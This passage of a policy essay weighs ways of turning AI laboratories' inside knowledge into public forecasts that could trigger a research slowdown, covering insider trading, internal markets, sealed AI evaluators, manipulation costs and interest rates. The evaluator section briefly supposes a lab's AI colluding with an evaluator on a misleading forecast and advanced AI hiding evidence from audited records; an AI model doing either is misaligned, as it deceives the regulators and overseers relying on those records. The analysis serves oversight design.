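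At least three methods could get what laboratories know into a public forecast without publishing the evidence. Employees could trade in public markets, laboratories could run internal markets and publish the prices, or AI models could read the laboratories' records and publish only probabilities.

### Employees who trade in public markets

Some employees already appear to trade on what they know. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites. The Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, also describes an analysis by the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total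 of $309,486 on the right outcome. Two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never bet again.

None of this proves that the traders were insiders. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts, large bets and unusual trading histories, and a confident outsider could fit that description. People are also more likely to notice a new wallet that wins than one that loses. But similar cases keep appearing. In December 2025, The Information found that four accounts had made over $13,000 by betting on a new OpenAI model shortly before GPT-5.2 came out. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google employee with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside information about what people were searching for.

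The argument for allowing insider trades is that they make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the site for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". An employee who knows a launch is certain will buy "Yes" at any price below a dollar, which raises the price everyone else sees.

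But the same trades make the market worse for everyone else. A model published in 1985 by the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom shows why. Take a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell, who starts out thinking that an event is 50% likely. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the answer, and the others buy or sell at random. If the event is going to happen, the chance that the next trader buys "Yes" is

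0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

If the event isn't going to happen, the chance of a purchase is 45%. A purchase therefore raises the market maker's estimate to 55%, so the market maker loses money on average if it sells "Yes" for less than 55 cents. For the same reason, it can't afford to pay more than 45 cents for "Yes".

| Insiders among traders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Estimate after five more purchases than sales |
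|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 73% |
| 40% | 30 cents | 70 cents | 99% |

With more insiders, the price approaches the truth much faster. But an ordinary trader now pays 20 cents more than the contract seems to be worth, instead of five. Some ordinary traders leave, which increases the share of insiders and raises that premium again. In the worst case, the market maker stops quoting prices and the public learns nothing from the market. Bartlett found that informed trades move prices more in markets on a single company, which suggests that contracts on one laboratory would be especially vulnerable.

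Employers have other reasons to object, because staff who trade on confidential information break a duty to the company and their bets can reveal a launch date to competitors. OpenAI's rules forbid using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (AppleInsider, 2026) reports a similar restriction in a November filing by Apple. *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026) finds that at least half of the most systemically important US banks limit their staff's personal trades.

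Exchanges have tightened their rules too. Kalshi imposed a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine on a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast over about $4,000 of trades, Fortune (2026) reports, and the editor's employer then fired them. Kalshi compares traders' names with employment records and other public data. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). A new federal rule will require US exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), but it may do little about anonymous wallets on Polymarket's international site.

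The bigger problem for a trigger is that most of the suspicious bets concerned launch dates. The browser bets came less than two days before the announcement, far too late to organise a slowdown. A single employee can know a launch date for certain, whereas METR needed data from across the company to estimate acceleration and still ended up with a wide range. An engineer who notices that experiments are finishing faster has useful evidence, but may have to wait years for a contract to settle.

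A laboratory could instead permit a few named employees to trade one contract with small sums, and publish each trade after a delay. With the laboratory's permission, the employees would not be breaching their duty to it, and the small sums would limit the harm to other traders. The exchange would need to exempt these employees from its ban, and the public would have to allow for the possibility that they might trade to please their employer or mislead a rival.

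### Markets inside the laboratory

A company can avoid most of the legal trouble by running a market that only its own staff can use. Companies have experimented with such markets since the 1990s, usually to forecast sales or deadlines.

An internal market at Siemens correctly predicted that a software project would miss its deadline when the company's normal planning tools suggested it could still finish on time. Individual employees may have known the project would be late but had little reason to tell their managers. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran small markets on printer sales. The markets were more accurate than the company's official forecast in six of the eight cases where the two could be compared.

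The best evidence comes from a 2015 study by Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz of markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, but they improved on expert forecasts at all three companies, reducing the average squared error by up to 25%. Google's traders were too optimistic about outcomes good for Google, and this bias shrank as they gained experience.

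These results support using internal markets for questions that settle within a few months, such as when a training run will finish or how much training costs will fall next quarter. They are weaker evidence for using markets to forecast whether AI will take over most research, because no company has had the chance to forecast that repeatedly. Google's bias could also appear at an AI laboratory, where staff who believe in the company's models may expect too much from them. Outside forecasters have tended to expect too little, so it would be useful to compare their forecasts with those of the staff.

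Abaluck suggests that laboratories give employees money that they must use to trade on prediction markets. This would bring in knowledgeable people who would not normally trade. Managers should not be able to see individual trades, since an employee might otherwise avoid betting against a project that a manager cares about.

Turning several internal prices into one public number takes some care. Suppose four laboratories each ask whether their own training costs will fall tenfold within a year, and their markets give 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory succeeds is

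1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 55%

The chance that at least one of the four laboratories succeeds would be 30% if the others succeeded only when the most likely one did, and 70% if no two ever succeeded together. The same four prices could therefore put that chance above or below a 40% trigger. The parties would have to agree on a formula for combining the prices or ask every laboratory's staff about the whole industry. Staff know less about other companies, but their answers would all be about the same event.

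Publishing a laboratory's price can also reveal its progress to rivals. If the price jumped the day after a large training run finished, they could guess that the run had gone well. Publishing monthly averages instead would hide the timing but delay the warning.

Rivals would have even more trouble trusting the price. The company chooses who can trade and what information they receive, and it could let them know which answer it prefers. An outside operator could run the software, select employees at random and confirm that the published price matches the trades, but it could not confirm that employees had traded on their honest opinions. Many of them own shares that might fall in value if a trigger fired.

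### AI models that read the records

Abaluck proposes that AI evaluators with read-only access to every frontier laboratory make the judgement instead of the laboratories' employees. A government agency or its contractor would run the evaluators, and laboratories above a certain size would have to keep records that an auditor could check.

The evaluators would work inside a secure environment with no outgoing network connection, and would output only probabilities and a sealed explanation for regulators. Ordinary commercial access would not be safe enough because Anthropic, for example, might learn about OpenAI's code if a normal version of Claude read it. The evaluators would also use public prediction market prices as evidence. Forecasts by proven human forecasters would supplement theirs until the models had an equally good track record.

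The number would update far more often than a human assessment like METR's. It would also cover several laboratories in the same way, which would make their figures easier to compare.

#### Checking the evaluators first

AI catastrophes are too rare to test forecasters on, so Abaluck would start with more common events. One test is whether inside information lets the evaluators beat public forecasts of outcomes such as release dates, unreleased models' benchmark scores and company valuations. Another is whether they can predict steps towards a dangerous event, such as minor biosecurity failures or an AI system's success at improving other models. Both tests should also compare the evaluators with prediction markets and superforecasters.

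Anthropic has already run an experiment that could become such a question. It gave Claude Mythos Preview the code for training a small neural network and asked for a faster version. Claude made training about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it about four times faster. Abaluck suggests repeating the experiment with larger models in place of the small network. Evaluators would forecast the speed-up before each attempt and learn the result soon afterwards.

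A useful addition would be to run each evaluator twice, once with the laboratory's records and once with only public information. The difference would show how much the access is worth. Suppose it lowers the average Brier score from 0.12 to 0.10, and the improvement on individual questions varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. With *n* independent questions, the average improvement has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*. To make 0.02 at least two standard errors,

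*n* ≥ (2 × 0.15/0.02)² = 225

With five questions a month at each of four laboratories, that would take just under a year, or longer if the outcomes are correlated.

AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on general questions by July 2026, which makes the plan more realistic than when Abaluck wrote it in June. But, as with human forecasters, passing these tests would not show that an evaluator could forecast AI taking over AI research. Even with records and interviews, METR would still have accepted anything from a modest acceleration to a threefold one.

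#### Secrecy, trust and concealment

The sealed environment reduces the risk of leaks, but it is also an attractive target because an intruder could reach several laboratories' secrets at once. The agency could limit the damage by keeping a separate installation at each laboratory and collecting only the probabilities. It would also be easier to persuade companies to take part, since their code would never leave the building.

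Governments and rivals would have to trust a forecast whose explanation they cannot read. They could still inspect the evaluators' instructions beforehand, and an independent auditor could confirm the result by running the same model on the same stored records. Using models from several developers would reduce the chance that one company's system favoured its maker. Abaluck would also keep the laboratories from knowing which models were in use, to make it harder for a laboratory's own AI to collude with an evaluator on a misleading forecast. However, parties who can't know which models produced a forecast have less reason to accept it.

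Concealment is harder to deal with. A laboratory that expects a high forecast to bring restrictions has a reason to leave evidence out of the records, and an advanced AI system might do so without its developers' knowledge. Abaluck proposes regular audits of whether the records are complete, with fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. The evaluators should also allow for missing evidence in their forecasts. These measures would probably deter a company from hiding an entire research programme, but would be less effective against many small omissions that each have an innocent explanation. Abaluck also accepts that nobody can entirely prevent concealment by AI systems.

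METR's work at Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation. A binding scheme would need a law or agreement that gave every laboratory the same duty to open its records. Abaluck thinks laboratories could run a pilot but have too little incentive to control the risk without outside regulation.

### Which number could a rival believe?

| | Inside information used | What the public sees | What a rival could verify |
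|---|---|---|---|
| Employees trade publicly | What individuals know and dare to use | The price and some trading data | That the trades took place, but rarely who made them or what they knew |
| Internal company markets | Many employees' judgements | A published price | That the price matches the trades, if an outsider runs the market |
| Abaluck's AI evaluators | Code, training runs and research notes at every laboratory | Probabilities | The method and calculation, but not that the records are complete |

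AI evaluators would have the most information and would treat laboratories most equally, but no government has set them up. Internal markets could start within months and would be good practice for short-term questions. Tolerating secret insider trading seems the worst choice for a trigger, because the price would depend on employees willing to break the rules, and rivals could not tell an informed bet from an attempt to manipulate the price.

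Human evaluators could fill the gap in the meantime. Although Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Laboratories could agree to let one evaluator inspect all of them every three months and publish the same few figures for each, which the laboratories could not redact. Traders in a public market could then bet on whether the next estimate of acceleration at any laboratory will exceed a stated level. They would still have to guess what the evaluator would find, but every quarter they would get an answer based on evidence they could not have seen themselves.

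## Paying for liquidity and measuring the cost of manipulation

A market price is a safe trigger only if it is expensive to manipulate, which depends on how much money other people will bet against the manipulator. Prediction markets now handle large sums, but very little goes to questions about AI. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, puts trading on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion. Around $68 billion of that was on parlays, which pay only if several bets all win. Chernikova (2026), in *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*, reports that financial and economic contracts together made up less than 1% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before 20 November.

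### How much people trade on AI

The figures below come from Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* and *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, Solflare, and Polymarket.

| Question | Date of figure | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of January 2026? (25 linked markets) | After settlement | $29.0 million |
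| Will Anthropic have the best AI model at the end of June 2026? | June 2026 | $1.82 million |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | January 2026 | $507,000 |
| What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be? | Early November 2026 | $319,000 |
| Will the US enact an AI safety bill before 2027? | June 2026 | $96,000 |
| Will OpenAI announce AGI before 2027? | June 2026 | $78,000 |

Contracts that settle within weeks attract the most money. Even the largest total, $29 million, is less impressive than it looks, because $7.5 million of it was traded on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would have the best model. The price of that contract ended at zero, and much of the trading may have been people collecting a small, nearly certain return by betting "No".

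Total volume also counts every trade since a contract opened, but a manipulator has to overcome only the orders currently open. In June, the contract on an AGI announcement had attracted 504 traders but had only $9,139 of liquidity, and the safety bill contract had $13,492 of liquidity. Orrery's *Will OpenAI have the best Math AI model* describes a contract with less than $1,000 of liquidity and $27 of trading in a day.

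Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much net buying usually accompanies a given price change. They used 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025, left out sudden bursts of one-sided trading, and calculated how far each contract's price moved per dollar. A move of five percentage points typically took $21,773 of net buying overall, $8,144 in technology markets, and $110,183 in sports markets. These figures are rough because only 43% of the contracts gave a clear enough estimate to include. They are also gross amounts, and a manipulator's final loss is smaller because the manipulator can resell the contracts.

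Obscurity gives markets that are cheap to manipulate some protection against people who want publicity. In the least prominent fifth of markets, moving the price five points cost about $5,200, but journalists cited only 0.55% of large moves within a week. In the most prominent fifth, it cost about $57,000, and journalists cited 6.9%. Dividing cost by citation rate gives between $0.7 million and $1.0 million per cited move across all five groups. A trigger would remove this protection because the laboratories would have promised to watch the contract, so a manipulator would need to pay only for the move.

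### Why long-dated contracts are thin

The interest lost while waiting for settlement discourages people who trade for profit. Other markets also attract people who want insurance, and *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* argues that too few firms have wanted to insure against AI's effects on employment to get such markets started.

Demand for this kind of insurance is low even in industries that hedge every day. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, offered Kalshi contracts to its power and gas clients and expected someone to try a small trade on weekly gas storage figures, but nobody did. Chernikova reports that the first customer was an environmental hedge fund with a position on California's carbon allowance auction, and that the broker had about five active clients at the time of her interview. A company that fears faster AI research would have even more trouble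 finding a suitable contract, because its losses would depend on what the research led to and when.

The low value of money after a catastrophe can push a price far below the probability. Suppose a trader thinks a catastrophe is 30% likely, but expects a dollar to be only a tenth as useful afterwards. At a price of *c*, the trader breaks even when

0.30 × 0.10 × (1 − *c*) = 0.70 × *c*

which gives *c* ≈ 0.04. The trader would pay at most 4 cents for a contract on an event they consider 30% likely. A contract on an earlier milestone, such as the fall in training costs in the draft question, avoids most of this distortion because money should still be useful when it settles.

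Thin trading also sustains itself, so someone has to pay to break the cycle. When few orders are waiting, traders pay more to buy and get less when they sell, so fewer people join.

### A market maker with a fixed maximum loss

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to do this in 2003. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula always offers to buy and sell, and a sponsor covers its losses. Let *y* and *n* be the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts that traders hold, each paying $1 if it wins. The formula keeps a running total:

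*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

Anyone who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of a small "Yes" purchase is

*p* = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The sponsor chooses *b*, the liquidity parameter. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price.

In a market with *b* = $100,000, *C* starts at *b* × ln 2, or about $69,300, when nobody holds anything and the price is 50%. Traders then pay the difference between the new *C* and this starting value. If the answer is "Yes", the sponsor owes *y* dollars. Because *C* is always greater than *y*, the sponsor can never lose more than the initial $69,300, however much people trade. Opening at a different price raises the limit. A market that opened at 10% could cost the sponsor up to *b* × ln 10, or about $230,000, if the event happened.

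The rule also rewards honesty, because a trader who cares only about expected profit does best by moving the price to the probability they believe. If a trader moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the profit is *b* × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if it doesn't.

#### The price of a false signal

Now suppose the price is 40%, which is also the true probability, and a manipulator wants it to be 60%. That takes about 81,100 "Yes" contracts at an average of 50 cents:

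up-front cost = $100,000 × ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ $40,500

The contracts are worth 40 cents each on average, or about $32,400 altogether, so the manipulator's expected loss is about $8,100 before anyone trades against the manipulation.

Most manipulators would not need to move a price by as much as 20 points. In the next table, the trigger's threshold is 40% and the price starts at the true probability.

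| True probability | Manipulator's aim | Up-front cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fire the trigger | $40,500 | $22,600 |
| 38% | Fire the trigger | $3,300 | $84 |
| 42% | Keep the price just below 40% | $4,900 | $83 |
| 60% | Keep the price just below 40% | $40,500 | $8,100 |

When the market price without manipulation would be two points from the threshold, a trader can push it across for less than the cost of a good restaurant meal. A slowly rising forecast would stay that close to the threshold for months.

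An attack costs more when other traders correct the price. If they push it back to 40% every day and the manipulator returns it to 60%, the manipulator loses another $8,100 on average each time. A month of this would cost about $243,000 in expected losses and tie up $1.2 million.

#### What a delay is worth

Even that is small compared with a large laboratory's stake in the result. Polymarket's commentary puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A company could keep selling its existing models during a research slowdown, so avoiding one is worth much less than that revenue. If a three-month slowdown cost a laboratory of that size just 1% of a quarter's revenue, avoiding it would be worth $170 million, about 21,000 times the expected loss of $8,100.

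A sponsor could try to close the gap by making the market deeper. *b* would have to be about $2.1 billion for the 20-point push to carry an expected loss of $170 million, and the sponsor would risk losing $1.45 billion. Honest traders would also have trouble moving the price. Raising it from 40% to 41% would take $35 million, so the price would probably stay near where the sponsor opened it.

The risk of punishment would deter a laboratory more than the trading loss would. US law forbids manipulating prices on regulated exchanges such as Kalshi, and exposure would damage a company that depends on governments and investors. But a state-backed laboratory might not worry about US law, and it would be hard to prove who was behind the trades on an exchange that allows anonymous accounts.

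A trigger also gives people reasons to push the price in either direction. A leading laboratory that wants to keep its lead could buy "No". A laggard could buy "Yes" to stop the leader, and a campaigner who wants a pause whatever the evidence could do the same. An investor with a $100 million bet against AI companies could also buy "Yes", since a 5% fall in their shares would bring in $5 million. These people would have little reason to trade the contract if nobody had agreed to act on it. A laboratory that could also influence settlement, for instance by refusing the evaluator access, might even profit from a dishonest "No".

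### Laboratory experiments

Early experimental evidence suggested that markets could resist manipulation. In a 2006 study by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, people traded an asset that could pay one of three amounts. The researchers ruled out one wrong amount for half of the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders could identify the right amount only by combining their information. In some sessions, certain traders earned a bonus that rose with the median trading price. They tried to push prices up but failed, because the other traders knew the direction of their bias and allowed for it.

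A later experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers who watched the trading and guessed whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value. As before, the manipulators tried to distort the market, but the observers guessed about as accurately as they had without manipulators.

In both studies, manipulators lost real money on bad trades. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, removed that restraint. Eight traders started each of 20 rounds with 300 units of cash, and each received a hint that was right two times in three. If six of the eight hints pointed to "Black", for example, the combined evidence made it 94% likely:

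2⁶ / (2⁶ + 2²) = 64/68

Forecasters who received no hints watched the market and divided 100 units between "Black" and "White". One condition added a manipulator in 16 of its 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the right answer, had plenty of cash, and did not have to pay for trading losses, but earned money only when forecasters invested in the wrong answer.

These manipulators destroyed the market's ability to combine the hints and misled the forecasters. Deck and colleagues ran only one session per condition and deliberately favoured the manipulators, so the result does not show how often a real attack would work. But a laboratory with $170 million at stake in an $8,100 trade is in much the same position as those manipulators.

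In the experiment, the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative. A trigger based on the midpoint between those offers might therefore be harder to manipulate than one based on the last trade. This advantage could disappear once everyone knew the rule, since a manipulator could post misleading offers and withdraw them before anyone accepted.

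### Attempts on real markets

Real election markets have usually recovered from manipulation. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied suspected attempts to manipulate US election betting in the early 20th century, when politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look stronger. They also placed 15 bets of their own in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election, run by the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. Prices nearly always moved at first, then soon returned close to their previous levels.

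It is hard to tell from a historical attack where the price would have gone without it, and 15 bets on two linked markets are too few to detect a small lasting effect. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger trial on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bought "Yes" in one group until each price rose by five percentage points, bought "No" in another until each price fell by five, and left the third alone. Many of the questions were about AI.

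The two groups they had traded in started about 10 points apart. If other traders had fully corrected the prices, the gap would have gone back to zero.

| Time after the trades | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

On these averages, a price that someone pushed from 38% to 43% would still be just under 41% two months later, and it would have stayed above a 40% threshold the whole time.

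In markets with at least the median number of traders, traders undid 33% of the push within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus recovered by 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. That second difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.096), but it makes sense that people would resist a false price more easily when they can check it against another forecast.

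Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why pushes last. Each simulated trader has their own estimate of the probability but may adjust it towards the market price. In the basic version, 11 traders ignore the price when forming their beliefs, and about 40% of the push disappears. When traders adopt the market price completely, nobody sees a reason to trade against it, so none of the push disappears. Traders might give the price a lot of weight when forecasting AI acceleration, because people have little else to go on when an event is unprecedented.

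The main trial excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Traders could donate their winnings to charity but couldn't turn them into cash, so they had little to gain from correcting prices. A follow-up used 110 markets in which traders could exchange winnings for dollars. The researchers spent an average of $15.72 per market to move prices by four points. Prices partly recovered, but on average remained higher where the researchers had bet "Yes" than where they had bet "No". Manifold closed these markets early, so the full sample covers only six days.

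These results don't show how a $100,000 or $1 million market would respond. The researchers also moved the price once and then stopped, whereas a laboratory could keep buying. But a sudden 20-point jump would look more suspicious than the small moves they tested. The safest conclusion is that prices in thin markets correct slowly, and most existing markets on distant AI milestones are thin.

### Can manipulators make prices more accurate?

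There is a good argument that manipulation partly defeats itself. In the example above, the manipulator's expected loss of $8,100 goes to whoever trades the price back from 60% to 40%. The chance to earn such sums gives people a reason to study the question, which may make the price more accurate than if nobody had tried to manipulate it.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this argument in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. The manipulator wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders don't know the exact target, but they allow for its average value, so a predictable bias has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can increase accuracy, because it raises the profit from being well informed.

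The argument holds only if someone can become informed. Anyone can buy weather data or commission an election poll, but outsiders can't buy the laboratories' internal records, however large the potential profit. They may also mistake a manipulator for an insider. If a large "No" order arrives shortly after a laboratory finishes a training run, it may be sensible for them to trade in the same direction.

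The wait for settlement also weakens correction. Suppose the contract pays out in two and a half years and interest is 4%. If the true probability of "Yes" is 40%, a "No" contract is worth 60 cents on average at settlement but only about 54 cents today. Traders who want at least the return a bank would give them will stop buying "No" once it costs 54 cents. If a manipulator pushes the price of "Yes" from 40% to 60%, these traders will therefore bring it back down only to 46%, which is still above the threshold.

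A forecaster can ignore a false price that disappears in a week, but a trigger without a waiting period might already have fired by then. Traders may not correct the price at all if they tend to follow each other. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models this case, with one large biased trader among others who partly follow the price.

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers who thought that manipulators might be present made too little use of the market's information and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market. A laboratory that did not want to slow down could exploit this without trading, just by suggesting that a rival had caused the latest rise in the market price.

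### Sponsorship, limits and medians

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* recommends sponsorship. An organisation that wants the information deposits money, and the exchange uses it to pay traders who post offers close to the current price. Polymarket already has this feature. Unlike a sponsor of Hanson's market maker, this sponsor does not take a position on the contract. But the traders can withdraw their offers when the news becomes confusing, which is when those offers matter most for a trigger. Hanson's market maker continues to offer prices at such times.

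The essay suggests AI laboratories as natural sponsors, since they have the money and an interest in the answers. But if the market serves as a trigger, a laboratory could weaken it by ending its payments. The parties should instead pay into a common fund before trading starts, and an independent trustee should release the money on a fixed schedule. Nobody knows how much would be enough, and the essay leaves the question open. A subsidy of around $70,000 would at least be a cheap test. At that level (*b* = $100,000), moving the price from 50% to 55% takes about $10,500, slightly more than in the typical technology market in Ibrahim and Zaki's data.

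Position limits are another option. If nobody could spend more than $5,000 on a contract, a manipulator would need nine accounts to move the example market from 40% to 60%. On an exchange that checks identities, those accounts would belong to nine people who could be questioned later. The limits also apply to anyone who wants to correct the price, so they help only if honest traders outnumber the people a manipulator can recruit.

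*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points out that much of the evidence for accurate markets comes from exchanges with strict limits. On the Iowa Electronic Markets, which long capped accounts at $500, prices beat polls in 451 of 596 comparisons made more than 100 days before an election, according to figures Nechepurenko cites. A market open to trades of any size might not do as well.

The parties could also use the median of several sources. Suppose three sources give 36%, 38% and 39%, and someone pushes the middle one to 60%. The median rises only to 39%, while the mean rises from about 38% to 45%. The manipulator would have to move two sources to get the median over a 40% threshold.

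If all three are markets of the same size, this roughly doubles the cost, which is still trivial for a laboratory. Mixing different kinds of source protects better against manipulation, because nobody can move a panel of named forecasters by buying contracts. A panel is also fairly cheap to run. A Metaculus employee, commenting on the sponsorship essay, put the prize pool for its tournament on AI and jobs at $35,000. But forecasters and AI models often look at market prices, so a false price may still distort their forecasts. Panel members should therefore give their estimates before seeing the market.

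A reasonable design would combine a sponsored market that has identity checks and position limits, an independent panel, and a set of AI forecasters, with their median as the official number. This would stop a casual trader from manipulating the number and make an attack by a laboratory easier to detect. The number would still not be safe enough to use as an automatic trigger for an expensive slowdown.

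### Interest rates as a signal

Some financial markets are so deep that even a large AI laboratory could not distort their prices for long. Investors trade roughly $1 trillion of US government bonds a day, for example. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that bond prices should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world.

Their reasoning starts with a standard model of saving:

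*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate (after inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is economic growth, and *θ* measures how quickly extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *x* is zero, *θ* is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 10%, they have less reason to save because they will be much richer later, so the rate rises to 11%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% yearly chance of extinction, they also have less reason to save, and the rate rises to 8%.

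In early 2023, Chow and his co-authors concluded from low long-term real interest rates that investors did not expect either kind of transformative AI within about 30 years. The argument is attractive because so much money is at stake and because nobody has to write or settle a question about AI.

Interest rates are too faint and ambiguous a signal to serve as a trigger, though. In this model, a 10% chance of the growth boom would raise rates by only about 0.8 points. Government borrowing, central bank decisions, a change in the demand for safe assets or AI companies' own borrowing could easily do the same. According to Polymarket's commentary, Anthropic has committed to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power, and spending on that scale can raise rates whether or not research is accelerating. Even a rise that was clearly due to AI would not show whether investors expected prosperity or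 disaster, and only disaster would call for a slowdown.

Investors may also be bad at pricing this risk. Someone who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing now and spending the money before it happens, which few people can do on a scale that would move the bond market.

### Share prices as a signal

AI company shares are more closely connected to the technology. Sarma and colleagues count investment in AI among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But investors are betting on future profits, which can change for many reasons besides the speed of a company's research.

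Expectations for Anthropic's valuation have already moved for reasons other than research progress. When the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, an instrument that tracked its expected value at listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. No research news accompanied this 14% fall. Later in the year, Polymarket's commentary reported that expectations for the company's valuation had fallen from $2 trillion, even though annual revenue growth was 1,300%. It attributed the decline to heavy losses, infrastructure costs and a weaker market for technology shares.

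Competition can also keep share prices from reflecting faster AI progress. If one laboratory automated its research, its shares might rise sharply while its rivals' fell sharply, and an index of AI companies could stay flat. If the same advance became available to everyone, competition might push down what companies charge and leave most of the benefit to customers, so profits could fall even as progress sped up.

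A contract on whether an AI share index will pass a certain level would remove the disagreement over definitions but would not track acceleration any better. It would also bring its own form of manipulation. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who buy a contract on an asset's price and then trade the asset just before settlement to make the contract pay out.

Deep markets are more useful for checking a thin one. If the price of an acceleration contract doubled in a day while the share prices of AI laboratories, chip makers and data-centre companies barely moved, the parties would have good reason, before stopping any research, to look at who had been buying the contract. The rise could still be justified, because shareholders may not have seen the evidence behind it.

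## Allowing for the effect of the response on the forecast

Even in a deep market that nobody manipulates, a price can fail as a trigger because traders allow for the response. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if the laboratories carry on and a 20% chance if they slow down. The laboratories have agreed to slow down if the price of a contract that pays $1 in the event of a disaster reaches 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, traders expect a slowdown, which makes the contract worth 20 cents, so they sell. If the price is lower, they expect no slowdown, which makes the contract worth 60 cents, so they buy. No price therefore matches the probability of disaster that would result from it.

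The same problem arises with other numbers. If slowing down always cuts the risk by two-thirds, even an otherwise certain disaster would have only a 33% chance after a slowdown, well below the threshold. So no price is consistent when the risk without a response is 50% or more, which is when the trigger is meant to apply.

Doubts about the laboratories' promise can produce a consistent price, but only if they are serious. Suppose traders think there is a chance *h* that the laboratories will slow down when the price reaches 50 cents. The contract is then worth 0.6 − 0.4*h* dollars, which is at least 50 cents only if *h* is 25% or less. The price can therefore settle above the threshold only if traders think the laboratories will probably ignore it.

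In practice, the price would probably stay near 50 cents. A trader who knows that the risk is 60% has a reason to buy at 45 cents but stop before 50, because crossing the threshold would cut the value of their contracts to 20 cents each. Someone who holds "No" contracts benefits from crossing it, because each is worth 40 cents without a slowdown and 80 cents with one. An owner of 100,000 "No" contracts therefore gains $40,000 if the trigger fires, while pushing "Yes" from 48 to 50 cents in the sponsored market with *b* = $100,000 costs about $3,900.

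### What economists have found about prices and policy

Central banks faced this problem first. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) considered a bank that sets policy according to private forecasts of inflation. If the bank aims for 2% and everyone expects it to succeed, every forecast will be 2%, and the bank will learn nothing from them about the shocks it has to offset. They found that when a bank strictly targets forecasts, there is usually no consistent set of expectations, and that looser rules based on forecasts tend to allow several. They concluded that a central bank also needs its own model of the economy.

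Birchler and Facchinetti (2007), in *Self-Destroying Prophecies?*, describe the same problem in bank supervision. Suppose a supervisor promises to make a bank raise new capital whenever it has to pay 5 percentage points more interest than the government, and the new capital always saves the bank. Investors who expect the rescue will not demand the extra 5 points, so the supervisor never acts and the bank may fail. A central bank may also never have to act if its promise to keep a currency within a band is fully credible, but its goal is a steady price, which would not be reassuring in a disaster contract.

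Real markets provide some evidence of this effect. Robert DeYoung and colleagues found in 2001 that investors demanded a smaller interest premium from troubled US banks after unexpectedly bad inspection results. The investors probably expected the supervisor to step in.

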